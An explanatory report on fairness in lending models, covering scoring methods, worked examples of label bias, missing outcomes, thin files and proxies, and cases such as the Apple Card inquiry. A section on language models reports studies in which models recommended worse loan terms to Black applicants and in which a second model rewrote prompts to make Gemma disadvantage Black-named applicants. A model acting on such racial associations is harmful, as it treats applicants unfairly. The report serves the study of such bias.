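# Fairness in predictive models for loan approval and other consequential decisions

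## How a lending model decides

Algorithmic fairness is the study of how decisions based on statistical predictions affect different groups of people, and when the differences are acceptable. Lending is the main example in this report. Traditionally, a loan officer read an application and judged whether the applicant would repay the loan. Large retail stores and finance companies began to replace that judgement with a calculated score in the late 1950s, and by the end of the 1970s most of the largest American banks, finance companies and card issuers used one, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007). Some lenders now make these decisions without human involvement. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies one of them, an American online platform whose software approves each loan and sets its price. American lenders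 have had a legal duty not to discriminate for about fifty years, and *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) describes the compliance programmes that grew out of that duty as probably the longest-running example of algorithmic fairness in practice.

Employers, courts, hospitals and public agencies use similar models to decide whom to hire, whom to release on bail, whom to offer extra medical care, and whose benefits to grant or check. The method is much the same across fields. Developers collect records of people whose outcomes are already known, fit a model to those records, and use it to estimate the outcome for a new person.

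### Past loans as training data

To build a model, a lender starts with its old loans. The applications supply the model's inputs, such as the record of earlier payments, the size of existing debts and the share of a credit limit already in use. The later history of each loan supplies the outcome. Credit analysts call an account that went well a "good" and one that went badly a "bad". Every input has to predate the outcome, because nobody knows a new applicant's future when they apply. According to the Federal Reserve, the usual method is to take two snapshots of the same people 18 to 24 months apart. All the inputs come from the first snapshot, and the outcome comes from the months in between.

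Someone also has to define default. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, used a sample of 301,536 credit scores from 2003 in which a person counted as a defaulter after falling at least 90 days behind on any account within the following 18 to 24 months. The choice of definition greatly changes the default rate. At a credit score of 620, a common cutoff for prime-rate loans, about 18% of people defaulted on some account by that definition, but the chance of default on any one new loan was about 2%.

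Training data is a set of past cases with known outcomes. It must include plenty of both repaid loans and defaults. Because most borrowers repay, model builders often sample troubled accounts more heavily than their share of the portfolio, and a traditional rule of thumb is to include at least 1,500 of them. In the US, the consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, applies the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 through Regulation B. To qualify as statistically sound under this regulation, a scoring system must be based on a comparison of creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, and the lender must revalidate it periodically.

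### From an application to a score

In principle, a lender could decide without a model by finding every past borrower whose application exactly matched the new one and calculating what share of them repaid. The textbook chapter *Classification* describes the ideal score in much this way, as a lookup table that gives the frequency of the outcome for each combination of inputs. In practice, no lender could fill the table, because there are too many combinations. A typical credit-scoring model in 2007 used eight to fifteen characteristics, and fifteen characteristics with three possible answers each make more than 14 million combinations, most of which would contain no past borrower. A model instead fits one formula to the whole sample, so that borrowers who resemble the applicant in some respects count as evidence even if none matches exactly.

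The standard formula is logistic regression. It takes the odds of repayment, p / (1 − p), where p is the probability of repayment, and sets their logarithm equal to a weighted sum of the inputs:

log( p / (1 − p) ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Each x is a fact from the application or the credit record, and each b is a weight. The fitting procedure picks the weights that make the outcomes in the training data most probable. Suppose an applicant's sum is 0.4, which corresponds to a probability of 0.6. A clean payment record that adds 1.8 would raise the sum to 2.2 and the probability to 0.9. The same record would raise another applicant's probability from 0.3 to about 0.72, because equal increases in the sum don't produce equal increases in probability. Because everything goes into one sum, strength in one factor can make up for weakness in another. A loan officer who works through a list of requirements,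 such as a maximum ratio of debt to income, may refuse an applicant with such a weakness at the first requirement.

Newer machine-learning methods also produce one number per applicant, but they don't calculate it as a simple sum. They can pick up interactions, such as a level of debt that matters only when income is low, and they can handle far more inputs. Coots and colleagues note that online lenders' models often rely on thousands. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* (2025) describes logistic regression as the historically predominant method and machine learning as still relatively underused in credit risk, partly because its results are harder to interpret and reproduce.

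Before using the model, the builder tests it on a hold-out sample, which is data that was not used to fit it. Many firms then convert the probability to a scale that is easier to read. The FICO score, the most widely used American credit score, commonly runs from 300 to 850, with higher scores meaning lower risk. According to its maker's figures, which the Federal Reserve reproduced, about 40% of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, compared with fewer than 1% among people who scored 760 or above. For simplicity, a score here means the model's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that an applicant will repay. If a lender's model predicts the probability of default instead, the score is one minus that probability.

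### From a score to a decision

A score settles nothing until the lender adds a threshold, the score at or above which it approves an applicant. The threshold follows from what the lender stands to gain and lose. Say a repaid loan earns g and a default loses l. A loan to someone who will repay with probability p then earns, on average, p·g − (1 − p)·l, and this is above zero when

p > l / (g + l).

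If gain and loss are equal, the threshold is one half. *Classification* gives the same figure for a decision-maker who wants to make the fewest mistakes and weighs both kinds equally.

Real lenders lose far more on a default than they earn on a good loan, so they set higher thresholds. Hardt and colleagues' case study assumed a lender that breaks even when 82% of borrowers repay, which was the repayment rate at a credit score of 620. On that assumption, one bad loan cancels the profit from about four and a half good ones. The industry has no standard figure. Each lender chooses a cutoff to suit its business, and many also use the score to set the interest rate.

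### A worked example

In an invented example, a lender receives 1,000 applications from group A and 1,000 from group B. Its model gives each applicant a score of 0.9, 0.6 or 0.3. In both groups, each score equals the share of applicants with that score who repay, so 90% of those who score 0.9 repay.

| Score | A: applicants | A: repay | A: default | B: applicants | B: repay | B: default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
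| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 60 | 300 | 270 | 30 |
| 0.6 | 300 | 180 | 120 | 400 | 240 | 160 |
| 0.3 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 300 | 90 | 210 |
| All | 1,000 | 750 | 250 | 1,000 | 600 | 400 |

A repaid loan earns the lender one unit and a default loses one, so the lender approves anyone whose probability of repayment is above 0.5. Here, that means everyone at 0.9 and 0.6, which earns the lender 860 units across the two groups. Lending only to people at 0.9 would earn 720, and lending to everybody would earn 700.

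In group A the lender approves 900 people. Of these, 540 + 180 = 720 repay and 60 + 120 = 180 default. It refuses the 100 people at 0.3, of whom 30 would have repaid and 70 would have defaulted. The same calculation for group B gives the rest of the table of outcomes.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, repaid (true positives) | 720 | 510 |
| Approved, defaulted (false positives) | 180 | 190 |
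| Refused, would have repaid (false negatives) | 30 | 90 |
| Refused, would have defaulted (true negatives) | 70 | 210 |
| Approval rate | 90% | 70% |
| Base rate | 75% | 60% |
| True positive rate | 96% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 72% | 47.5% |

The base rate is the share of a group that repays, whether approved or not. The true positive rate is the share of a group's eventual repayers whom the lender approves, which is 720 out of 750 in group A. The false positive rate is the share of a group's eventual defaulters whom the lender approves, which is 180 out of 250 in group A. "Positive" always means the good outcome (repayment) or the favourable decision (approval).

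Accuracy, the share of cases in which the decision matches the outcome, is the obvious measure of how good the score is, but a weak one. Accuracy in group A is 79%, and a lender that approved everyone in the group would still be right 75% of the time. *A comparative analysis of machine learning algorithms for predicting probabilities of default* points to this weakness in credit data, where most people repay and the costly error is the missed default.

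Analysts therefore often use the AUC, a measure that does not depend on any one threshold. As the threshold falls from 1 to 0, the true positive rate and the false positive rate both rise from 0 to 100%. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots one rate against the other, and the AUC is the area under it. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen repayer scores above a randomly chosen defaulter, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

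Group A contains 750 × 250 = 187,500 possible pairs of one repayer and one defaulter. The repayer has the higher score in 115,200 of these pairs, and the two tie in another 56,100. The AUC counts each tie as half, so it is (115,200 + 28,050) / 187,500, or 0.76. Group B's AUC is also 0.76, so by this measure the score ranks people about equally well in both groups. Lenders often also report the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is the widest gap between the true positive rate and the false positive rate at any threshold. It differs between the groups, at 48 percentage points in A and 37.5 in B.

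The example assumes that the lender knows every applicant's true risk, which rules out errors in the scores as an explanation for any difference between A and B. Real lenders have only estimates, based on records that may be wrong or incomplete. They also never see the two "refused" rows of the table, because a person without a loan has nothing to repay. Later versions of the example drop the assumption.

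### One rule, two approval rates

Now suppose A and B are men and women, or two racial groups. Group membership is then a protected attribute, a characteristic on which the law forbids discrimination. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act at first covered only sex and marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age, the receipt of public assistance and the good-faith exercise of consumer credit rights, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026).

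American law distinguishes two forms of discrimination. Disparate treatment means deciding based on a protected attribute. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B* gives the example of a lender relaxing its credit standards for a nonminority applicant but not for a similarly placed minority applicant, which it treats as illegal even without conscious intent. Disparate impact means a neutral practice that disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The CFPB now holds that the credit statute does not cover disparate impact, though courts have consistently taken the opposite view.

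The lender in the example applies a threshold of 0.5 to all 2,000 applicants without considering their group. It approves 90% of group A and 70% of group B. Whether this difference is fair depends on what fairness requires.

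## How bias gets into a model

In the worked example, the gap in approval rates reflects a real difference in repayment, not a mistake by the model. In *A Literature Review on Bias in Supervised Machine Learning*, a research note for Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, Bogiatzis-Gibbons, Charles and colleagues (2024) use "bias" only for unjustified differences and warn that a gap in outcomes between groups does not by itself prove bias. Real models also produce gaps unrelated to risk. The causes lie at several points between the loan records and the decision. A lender's ordinary tests miss many of these causes because the test data come from the same records as the training data.

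### Wrongly recorded outcomes

A model learns from recorded outcomes, called labels. Label bias occurs when the labels are wrong more often for one group than for another. Suppose a lender's staff gave late payers in group A a few weeks to catch up but immediately marked late payers in group B as defaulters. As a result, the records wrongly show one in five group B borrowers who eventually repaid as defaulters, while group A's records are correct. For now, this example assumes that every past applicant got a loan, so no outcomes are missing.

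| True chance of repaying | B: applicants | Really repay | Recorded as repaid | Score the model learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 300 | 270 | 216 | 0.72 |
| 0.6 | 400 | 240 | 192 | 0.48 |
| 0.3 | 300 | 90 | 72 | 0.24 |

With the threshold still at 0.5, the lender now refuses the middle 400 people, and group B's approval rate falls from 70% to 30%. Its true positive rate falls from 85% to 45%, because only 270 of the 600 people who would repay get a loan. The lender's earnings from group B also fall, from 320 units to 240.

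The lender's tests give little sign of trouble. A score is calibrated if the people who receive it repay at the rate it predicts, and this one appears to be, because 216 of the 300 people who score 0.72 are recorded as repaying, which is exactly 72%. Lending to the middle 400 would earn 80 units, but based on the records it appears to lose 16. The model ranks the members of group B as well as before and only gives them all lower scores, but the group's AUC measured against the records falls from 0.76 to 0.70. An analyst could easily mistake this drop for a sign that group B is harder to predict.

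All this assumes that the model can tell the groups apart, either directly or through a proxy, which is a permitted input that carries information about a protected attribute. Otherwise, it would learn a single middle score of about 0.53 for both groups, and the lender would keep approving everyone with that score.

Prejudice enters a model more directly when the model learns from loan officers' past decisions instead of from repayments, because it then copies whatever the officers did. How much prejudice those decisions contain has to be measured. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, attributes most of the recent racial gap in American mortgage denials to observable risk factors. The remaining gap is 1 to 2 percentage points, and at least some of it is due to risk factors that the researchers could not observe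 directly.

### Missing outcomes

Lenders can't observe whether the people they refuse would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. Courts have it too, because a judge can see how a defendant behaves on bail only if the judge grants it.

The lender with correct records approves everyone at 0.9 and 0.6. It knows that 510 of the 700 people it approved in group B repaid, but not how many of the 300 it refused would have. Anywhere from none to all of them might have repaid, so group B's base rate could be between 51% and 81%, and its true positive rate between 63% and 100%. Group A's base rate could be between 72% and 82%. Because the base rate ranges overlap, the lender cannot establish from the outcomes alone that group A repays more often.

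Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, derive limits of this kind for the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its fairness. To get a single answer instead of a range, they assume that outcomes are "missing at random", meaning that approved and refused applicants with the same recorded characteristics would have repaid at the same rate. They also need some applicants with each combination of recorded characteristics to have received a loan.

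Lenders often drop refused applicants from the data. The alternative is reject inference, which is guessing how those applicants would have repaid. The simplest method is to assume that they would have repaid at the same rate as approved applicants with similar files. This goes wrong if loan officers relied on information that isn't in the files. Suppose that, among people with a score of 0.6, the officers approved only those who mentioned a secure new job. These borrowers were safer than other people with similar files, so the guess for the refused applicants would be too high. In the worked example, the lender approved nobody with a score of 0.3, so it has no similar borrowers to base a guess on. It would have to assume that the pattern at higher scores continues down to 0.3.

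Refused applicants' other debts can support a better guess about whether they would have repaid. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, checked whether refused mortgage applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity credit line in the two years after they applied. More than 90% of applicants had some loan on file. Among approved applicants, this measure was highly correlated with default on the mortgage itself. Nobody can confirm that the correlation is equally strong among refused applicants, because they have no mortgage to default on.

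Every form of reject inference has this limit, because the lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid. To check its guesses, a lender has to approve some people it would normally refuse, preferably picked at random. In the worked example, 100 such loans to people at 0.3 would cost about 40 units.

### Thin credit files

Blattner and Nelson used their measure to find out whether credit scores work equally well for different groups. They linked the credit files of 50 million Americans, covering 2009 to 2017, to marketing and property records, and inferred each person's race or ethnicity from name and address. They tested VantageScore 3.0, a widely used commercial score, on mortgage applicants. Its AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for other applicants, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

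Much of the gap came from thin files, which cover few accounts or few years. The AUC was 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with ten to fourteen, and minority applicants were about twice as likely to have only one or two. The score also worked less well for people who had defaulted before or had never had a mortgage. Differences like these explained about half of the gap. Most of the rest arose among people with no past default. Blattner and Nelson added records from payday lenders, which often don't report to the main credit bureaus, but this did not narrow the gap. Less stable incomes may be part of the explanation, because a sudden loss of income can cause a first default that nothing in the file predicts.

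Noise matters because it pulls each person's estimate towards an average. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, with the credit score as the only signal, a lender's best estimate of an applicant's risk is

estimate = w × signal + (1 − w) × group average,

where w lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as the signal gets noisier. Take the extreme case in which group B's files contain no useful information. Everyone in the group then gets its average score of 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender approves all 1,000 people and earns 200 units instead of 320. With a threshold of 0.82, like that of the lender in Hardt and colleagues' case study, it approves nobody, not even the 300 people whose real chance of repaying is 0.9. Thin files therefore do most harm to good borrowers in a group whose average falls below the threshold.

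In a simulation that left each group's actual risk unchanged, Blattner and Nelson estimated that equally precise credit scores would cut the gaps in mortgage approval rates by about half. *Making AI Credit Decisions Fairer Without Sacrificing Performance* (Ying, 2026) describes a study by Ying and Haokun Du of 1.53 million loan applications with 465 inputs each. All four types of machine-learning model they tried were less accurate for applicants with sparse histories, by up to 20% on some measures. Ying and Du grouped applicants by how complete their files were, not by race, so the results confirm this weakness but don't show which racial groups it affects.

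### The wrong target

Even complete and accurate records can bias a model if they measure the wrong thing. In the best-known case, American health systems used a commercial algorithm to select patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same risk score, with more signs of uncontrolled illness. The algorithm predicted the cost of care, which its users treated as a measure of need. Black patients had less access to care, so the health system had spent less on them than on equally ill White patients. Removing the disparity would have raised the share of Black patients among those receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

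The algorithm predicted costs well. Its predictions were equally accurate for both groups, according to *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, and *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that it would have passed a conventional test of validity. The manufacturer confirmed the bias in data on more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with the predicted number of active chronic conditions, which reduced the bias by 86% on one measure. Later research has looked for ways to catch a bad target early. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents one such method, AEquity. Its developers compared total costs, avoidable costs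 and chronic conditions as possible targets, and found that a sample of 1,024 patients was enough to identify the least biased.

Credit has a similar problem with the definition of default, because people are far more likely to default on some account than on any one new loan. If a lender predicts default on a new loan with a model trained on defaults on any account, the model will underrate any group whose members fall behind on old debts more often but are no more likely to default on a new loan.

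### Accuracy on average

The fitting procedure itself can favour a large group over a small one. It selects the formula that best fits the whole sample, and all errors count equally, so the larger group has more influence on the result. Suppose 900 past borrowers from a large group and 100 from a small one had the same entry in their files, such as a recent change of address. Of those in the large group, 40% repaid, compared with 80% of those in the small group. If nothing else in the files separates the groups, the best-fitting score for all of them is the overall repayment rate, 440 out of 1,000, or 0.44. With a threshold of 0.5, the lender refuses every applicant with that entry, including those in the small group who would have repaid.

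The size of this effect depends on how often the same entry means different things in different groups. Blattner and Nelson found little sign of such differences in American credit files. They trained their own models on 364,979 mortgage applicants, about 23% of them from minorities, using up to 219 facts from each credit file. Training a separate model for each group left the gap in accuracy almost unchanged, and so did giving the smaller group more weight. The separate models relied on similar inputs in similar ways. These results suggest that the gap comes mainly from the contents of the files rather than the fitting procedure.

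### What more data can cure

More records of the same kind reduce errors that come from chance. If a lender estimates a repayment rate of 60% from 100 past borrowers, the standard error, which measures how far such an estimate typically is from the true rate, is about 5 percentage points. With 10,000 borrowers, it is about half a point. Chance errors are larger for small groups, so extra records of their members help reduce them. Those records also help a flexible model find patterns that hold only in the small group.

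More records don't correct a consistent recording error. As records accumulate, the estimate for the middle of group B converges on 0.48 instead of 0.6, and the lender has more reason to trust it. The lender would do better to check a sample of recorded defaults against the actual payments. To fix thin files, it needs more information about each person. More loans to the kinds of people it already approves reveal little about those it refuses, and more medical bills don't make cost a measure of illness.

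### Language models that judge applications

General-purpose language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, learn mainly from huge quantities of text, so they can pick up associations between race and credit that nobody has checked against repayments. Lenders do not normally let such a model decide an application by itself, but researchers test the models on loan decisions because any bias they find could also appear in the customer-service and risk-assessment tools that lenders are adopting. They usually submit the same application more than once, changing only the applicant's stated or implied race.

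*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of racial bias using 1,000 real mortgage applications. In April 2024, the researchers gave each application to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo six times, using three different credit scores and describing the applicant as Black or white at each score. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for white applicants, and interest rates 0.35 points higher. All eight models in the study, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, recommended higher rates for Black applicants. When only a name implied race, GPT-4 Turbo's gaps were smaller, at 1.3 points for approval and 0.10 points for interest rates. In a separate sample of real loans, Black and white borrowers had similar delinquency rates, so the gaps did not seem to reflect a difference in risk.

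Telling GPT-4 Turbo to "use no bias" eliminated its approval gap and cut its interest gap by about 60%. In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) suspect that such instructions hide bias without removing it. They found large racial gaps in open models from July 2024, whose internal workings anyone can inspect. By adjusting those workings directly, they reduced the gap in loan terms by a third on average.

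Tests that vary applicants' names have found much less bias in newer models. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. On a five-point scale, loan applications with Black-sounding names scored 0.045 points higher than the same applications with White-sounding names. The study used only 12 loan profiles, and its test in which models ranked loan applicants side by side could have missed a penalty smaller than about 0.13 places.

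Hiring studies support the same conclusion. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested fourteen models, from GPT-3.5 to recent ones, and only one favoured White-sounding names. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found small but consistent differences in some hiring tests, with White male names scoring lowest. They also found that a fair model can look biased if an auditor compares the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two repeat runs. By chance alone, the spread of six random numbers is on average about 2.25 times that of two.

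Some models are still biased, however. In *Hidden in the Reasons*, Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues (2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from neighbourhoods with large minority populations and replaced only the neighbourhood data with data from a mostly White area of similar income. Three of the four small open models they tested denied the original versions significantly more often. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, for Llama-3.1-8B and Hispanic neighbourhoods in New York. Telling this model to ignore neighbourhood demographics reduced its average gap from 12.0 to 5.6 points, but telling it to act as a fair-lending examiner widened the gap to 14.1. One model also cited credit history more often for minority neighbourhoods, although the applications contained no credit history.

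The missing credit data may have inflated these gaps by leaving the models with little other information. The prompts also stated the minority share of each neighbourhood outright, a much stronger signal than a name. The choice of signal matters in general. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) describes a test by Tonneau and colleagues with 14.8 million prompts, in which different signals of the same group changed the models' responses in only partly overlapping ways.

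Names can also matter before the loan decision. In *MortarBench* (2026), a test of models that process mortgage paperwork, researchers added deposits from people and companies with non-English names to applicants' bank statements. When the models were asked which deposits could be of foreign origin, they picked out these deposits in 74% of cases, although the name was the only sign of foreign origin.

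A model that treats names equally may still contain racial associations. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) tested Google's Gemma 3 model on 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name, and found no racial gap in approvals. But the model's internal activity for the two versions of an application diverged more with each layer. By amplifying this difference and adding it back into the middle layers, the researchers could reverse nearly all of the approvals for applicants with White-sounding names. They amplified it up to forty times, so the experiment does not show that the difference affects decisions in normal use. However, a second language model was able to rewrite the prompt so that Gemma disadvantaged applicants with Black-sounding names, even though the prompt did not ask for biased decisions.

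## Leaving race and sex out of the model

The simplest way to stop a model from discriminating is to withhold protected attributes, such as race and sex, from it. Researchers call this fairness through unawareness, or blindness. The argument for it is that a model cannot use an applicant's race or sex if it never receives them, and that a rule that uses neither treats people alike. If both claims are true, a lender can show that its model is fair by checking the list of inputs.

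The history of lending gives some support for leaving race and sex out. Before the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, credit managers relied on "judgment" or "intuition", and women typically had to provide a male co-signer whatever they earned, according to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021). Lenders adopted statistical scoring partly to remove such prejudice. In the early 1990s, mortgage lenders denied Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often than White applicants with similar recorded risks. The gap has since fallen to 1 to 2 points, which *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* attributes to better compliance with fair lending law.

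### How weak proxies combine

The first premise fails if the other inputs reveal the attribute. A single input rarely reveals much. Suppose that groups A and B are the same size, and that 60% of group B and 40% of group A hold a certain type of bank account. Guessing an applicant's group from this fact alone would be right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. The odds that an account holder belongs to group B are 1.5 to 1. But if a model has five facts like this, and they are independent within each group, the odds multiply to 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, for an applicant with all five, which is a probability of 88%.

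The lender whose staff wrongly recorded one in five of group B's repayers as defaulters has 300 middle applicants in group A and 400 in group B. All of them have a true 0.6 chance of repaying, but the lender's records show repayment rates of 60% for group A and 48% for group B. If the model cannot tell the groups apart, the lender approves them all. This can change if the model also uses facts that have no bearing on repayment but are more common in one group. The best-fitting score for people with a given number of these facts is their recorded repayment rate, which falls below the 0.5 cutoff for approval when more than five in six of them belong to group B.

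| Facts available | Groups guessed correctly | Refused, out of 300 in A | Refused, out of 400 in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 68% | 3 | 31 |
| 15 | 79% | 10 | 161 |
| 25 | 85% | 10 | 234 |

With fifteen facts, the lender refuses about 40% of these people in group B and 3% in group A, although they are all equally likely to repay and the model never received their group. Real inputs overlap, as when an applicant's postcode repeats some of what their income already indicated, so adding inputs reveals group membership more slowly than in this example.

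The extra facts matter here only because the errors in the records differ between the groups. Correct records would show the middle applicants repaying at 60% in both groups, and a model with enough data would give the extra facts no weight. So evidence that inputs can reveal a protected attribute doesn't show that a lending model uses them to infer it.

An audit of Taiwanese credit-card data illustrates the difference. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) tried to predict the sex of 30,000 customers from the rest of their records. The best of twelve versions of the test reached an AUC of 0.65. Versions that included age and marital status did better than those restricted to financial data, in which the credit limit and the latest bill were the strongest predictors. The models that predicted default from the same data passed the standard checks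 for gaps between men and women. Navya and colleagues conclude that such checks miss hidden discrimination. Their test shows that the records contain information about sex, but it doesn't measure how much the default models relied on that information.

### Proxies and legitimate predictors

A lender could try to remove the proxies as well, but nearly every useful input is correlated with group membership. In the worked example, 300 of the 400 people who score 0.3 belong to group B, so a low score predicts someone's group better than the bank account did. The score is also accurate, because in each group 30% of the people with that score repay.

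If the lender dropped every correlated input, it would have to give everyone the same score, the overall repayment rate of 0.675, and then approve everybody or nobody, depending on its threshold. Approval rates would be equal between groups either way, but even approving everybody would cut the lender's earnings from 860 units to 700.

A better test is whether an input predicts repayment within each group. Suppose having the bank account has no connection with repayment in either group. Across both groups, 66% of people with the account repay, compared with 69% of those without it, because more account holders belong to group B, which has the lower base rate. The account is purely a proxy for group, whereas a score of 0.3 indicates the same risk in either group. Many inputs fall in between. A neighbourhood can indicate race and also reflect local house prices, which affect a borrower's ability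 to repay by selling their home. To see how much of an input's weight comes from its link with group, an analyst can add group membership to the model and check how far the weight shrinks.

Removing a good predictor can even make matters worse. If the lender deleted payment records but kept the bank account, the model might rely more on the account to replace the information those records had supplied. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (Atif and Giudici, 2026) describes work by Hurlin and colleagues that found this kind of substitution in credit scoring. Dropping a suspect input and refitting the model did not necessarily restore fairness, and it could greatly reduce accuracy. Muting the input's effect without refitting sometimes improved fairness with less loss of accuracy.

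### Flexible models and American mortgages

Machine learning can extract more information than logistic regression from the same inputs, possibly including more about race. Fuster, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues examined the consequences for American mortgages in *Predictably Unequal?* (2020). They linked application records, which include race, to the payment histories of 9.4 million loans made between 2009 and 2013. They then predicted which borrowers would fall at least 90 days behind within three years. They used logistic regression and a random forest, which combines many decision trees, and gave neither model the borrowers' race.

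The random forest was more accurate than logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.863 against 0.852, but its benefits were uneven. According to the researchers' summary of the study, the random forest rated about 65% of White and Asian borrowers as less risky than logistic regression did, compared with about 50% of Black and Hispanic borrowers.

There are two possible explanations, flexibility and triangulation. If the true relationship between income and default is a curve, a flexible model will follow it, and a group with more members at the unfavourable points on the curve will receive worse predictions even if race has no effect of its own. In triangulation, the model combines inputs to infer race. For example, if group B has the same average income as group A but more very low and very high incomes, a straight line can't use income to distinguish group B, but a curve can, by raising the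 predicted risk at both ends.

To separate these explanations, Fuster and colleagues gave the models race as an input. If race itself barely improves the predictions, inferring it can't improve them much either. Adding race raised the AUC of the logistic regression by 0.0004 and that of the random forest by 0.0007. Flexibility accounted for roughly 90% of the combined gain in AUC, whether they added race first or last. On one other measure, the share of predicted defaults that happened, flexibility's contribution was as low as 69%. The other inputs did contain information about race, since they could be used to predict whether a borrower was Black or Hispanic with an AUC of about 0.75, but this information did little to improve predictions of default.

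These percentages describe overall accuracy, though, and a change that barely affects it can matter a lot to a small group. They also come from models with a few dozen conventional inputs. Models with thousands of inputs have more scope to triangulate race or sex.

The study also simulated a competitive market in which lenders set interest rates from each model's predictions. Switching to the random forest raised the acceptance rate for Black borrowers from 77.7% to 79.3%, and for White borrowers from 90.3% to 91.1%, so the gap narrowed slightly. The gap in average interest rates widened, from about 0.11 to 0.15 percentage points. Hurtado and Sakong (2024), in *Racial Disparities in the US Mortgage Market*, found a similar pattern in real lending, where automated underwriting was associated with smaller racial disparities in access to mortgages but slightly larger ones in their cost.

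### One rule for unequal records

The second premise, that a rule which ignores race treats people alike, is true only in the sense that people with identical records get identical decisions. The records may reflect unequal treatment. For example, credit reports often include unpaid payday loans but seldom repaid ones, so payday borrowers can damage their credit scores but not improve them, as the New York State Department of Financial Services points out. The department also cites a 2012 settlement over Wells Fargo's steering of Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while it offered prime loans to similarly qualified White borrowers. Borrowers are more likely to default on a subprime loan than on a prime one, even when they are otherwise similar. A model that later counted those defaults against the borrowers would be using a real predictor of risk that discrimination had helped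 to create.

Differences in the records are large. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) compares White and Black applicants for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022.

| Average or rate | White applicants | Black applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Denial rate | 9.5% | 17.0% |
| Income | $204,500 | $143,600 |
| Loan as a share of property value | 79.0% | 86.7% |
| Debt payments as a share of income | 36.2% | 39.1% |
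| Minority share of neighbourhood population | 27.2% | 57.7% |

The first three differences listed below the denial rate bear directly on a loan's risk. The case for using a neighbourhood's minority share is much weaker, because that share is close to a direct measure of race.

The automated systems that assess most American mortgages for the government-backed programmes are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood location. *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* reports that they still recommend approval less often for Black and Hispanic applicants. Black applicants' average credit score was more than 40 points lower than White applicants', but a gap in recommendations remained even after the researchers adjusted for credit scores and the other risk factors in their data. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to factors that the systems use but the study's data lacked,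 such as savings. This inference is reasonable because the systems cannot respond to race itself, but it does not show whether each factor deserves the weight it is given.

Lenders often add stricter standards of their own for all applicants. The strictest lenders had the largest unexplained racial gaps in denials, and the least strict had gaps close to zero. Stricter lenders also had fewer loans go bad than their borrowers' recorded risks would predict, so the extra standards seem to detect real risk that the records miss. The researchers still question whether the standards are fully justified when the government bears most of the credit risk.

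A blind model can also be less reliable for some groups than for others. Atif and Giudici trained four types of model on American mortgage data with race left out, and in all four, the size of the errors differed between racial groups by more than chance would explain. Coots and colleagues found that a blind model can consistently overstate one group's risk and understate another's.

### The Apple Card complaint

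In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that his credit limit on the new Apple Card was 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and lived in a state where spouses share property. A co-founder of Apple said he had also received much better terms than his wife. Many people blamed the algorithm used by Goldman Sachs, the bank that issued the card. Within days the bank raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

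The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated whether the bank had discriminated against women. It reviewed several thousand pages of records, interviewed people who had complained, and ran a regression on nearly 400,000 New Yorkers' applications from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the department found no evidence of disparate treatment or disparate impact. It criticised the bank for poor customer service and for failing to explain its decisions.

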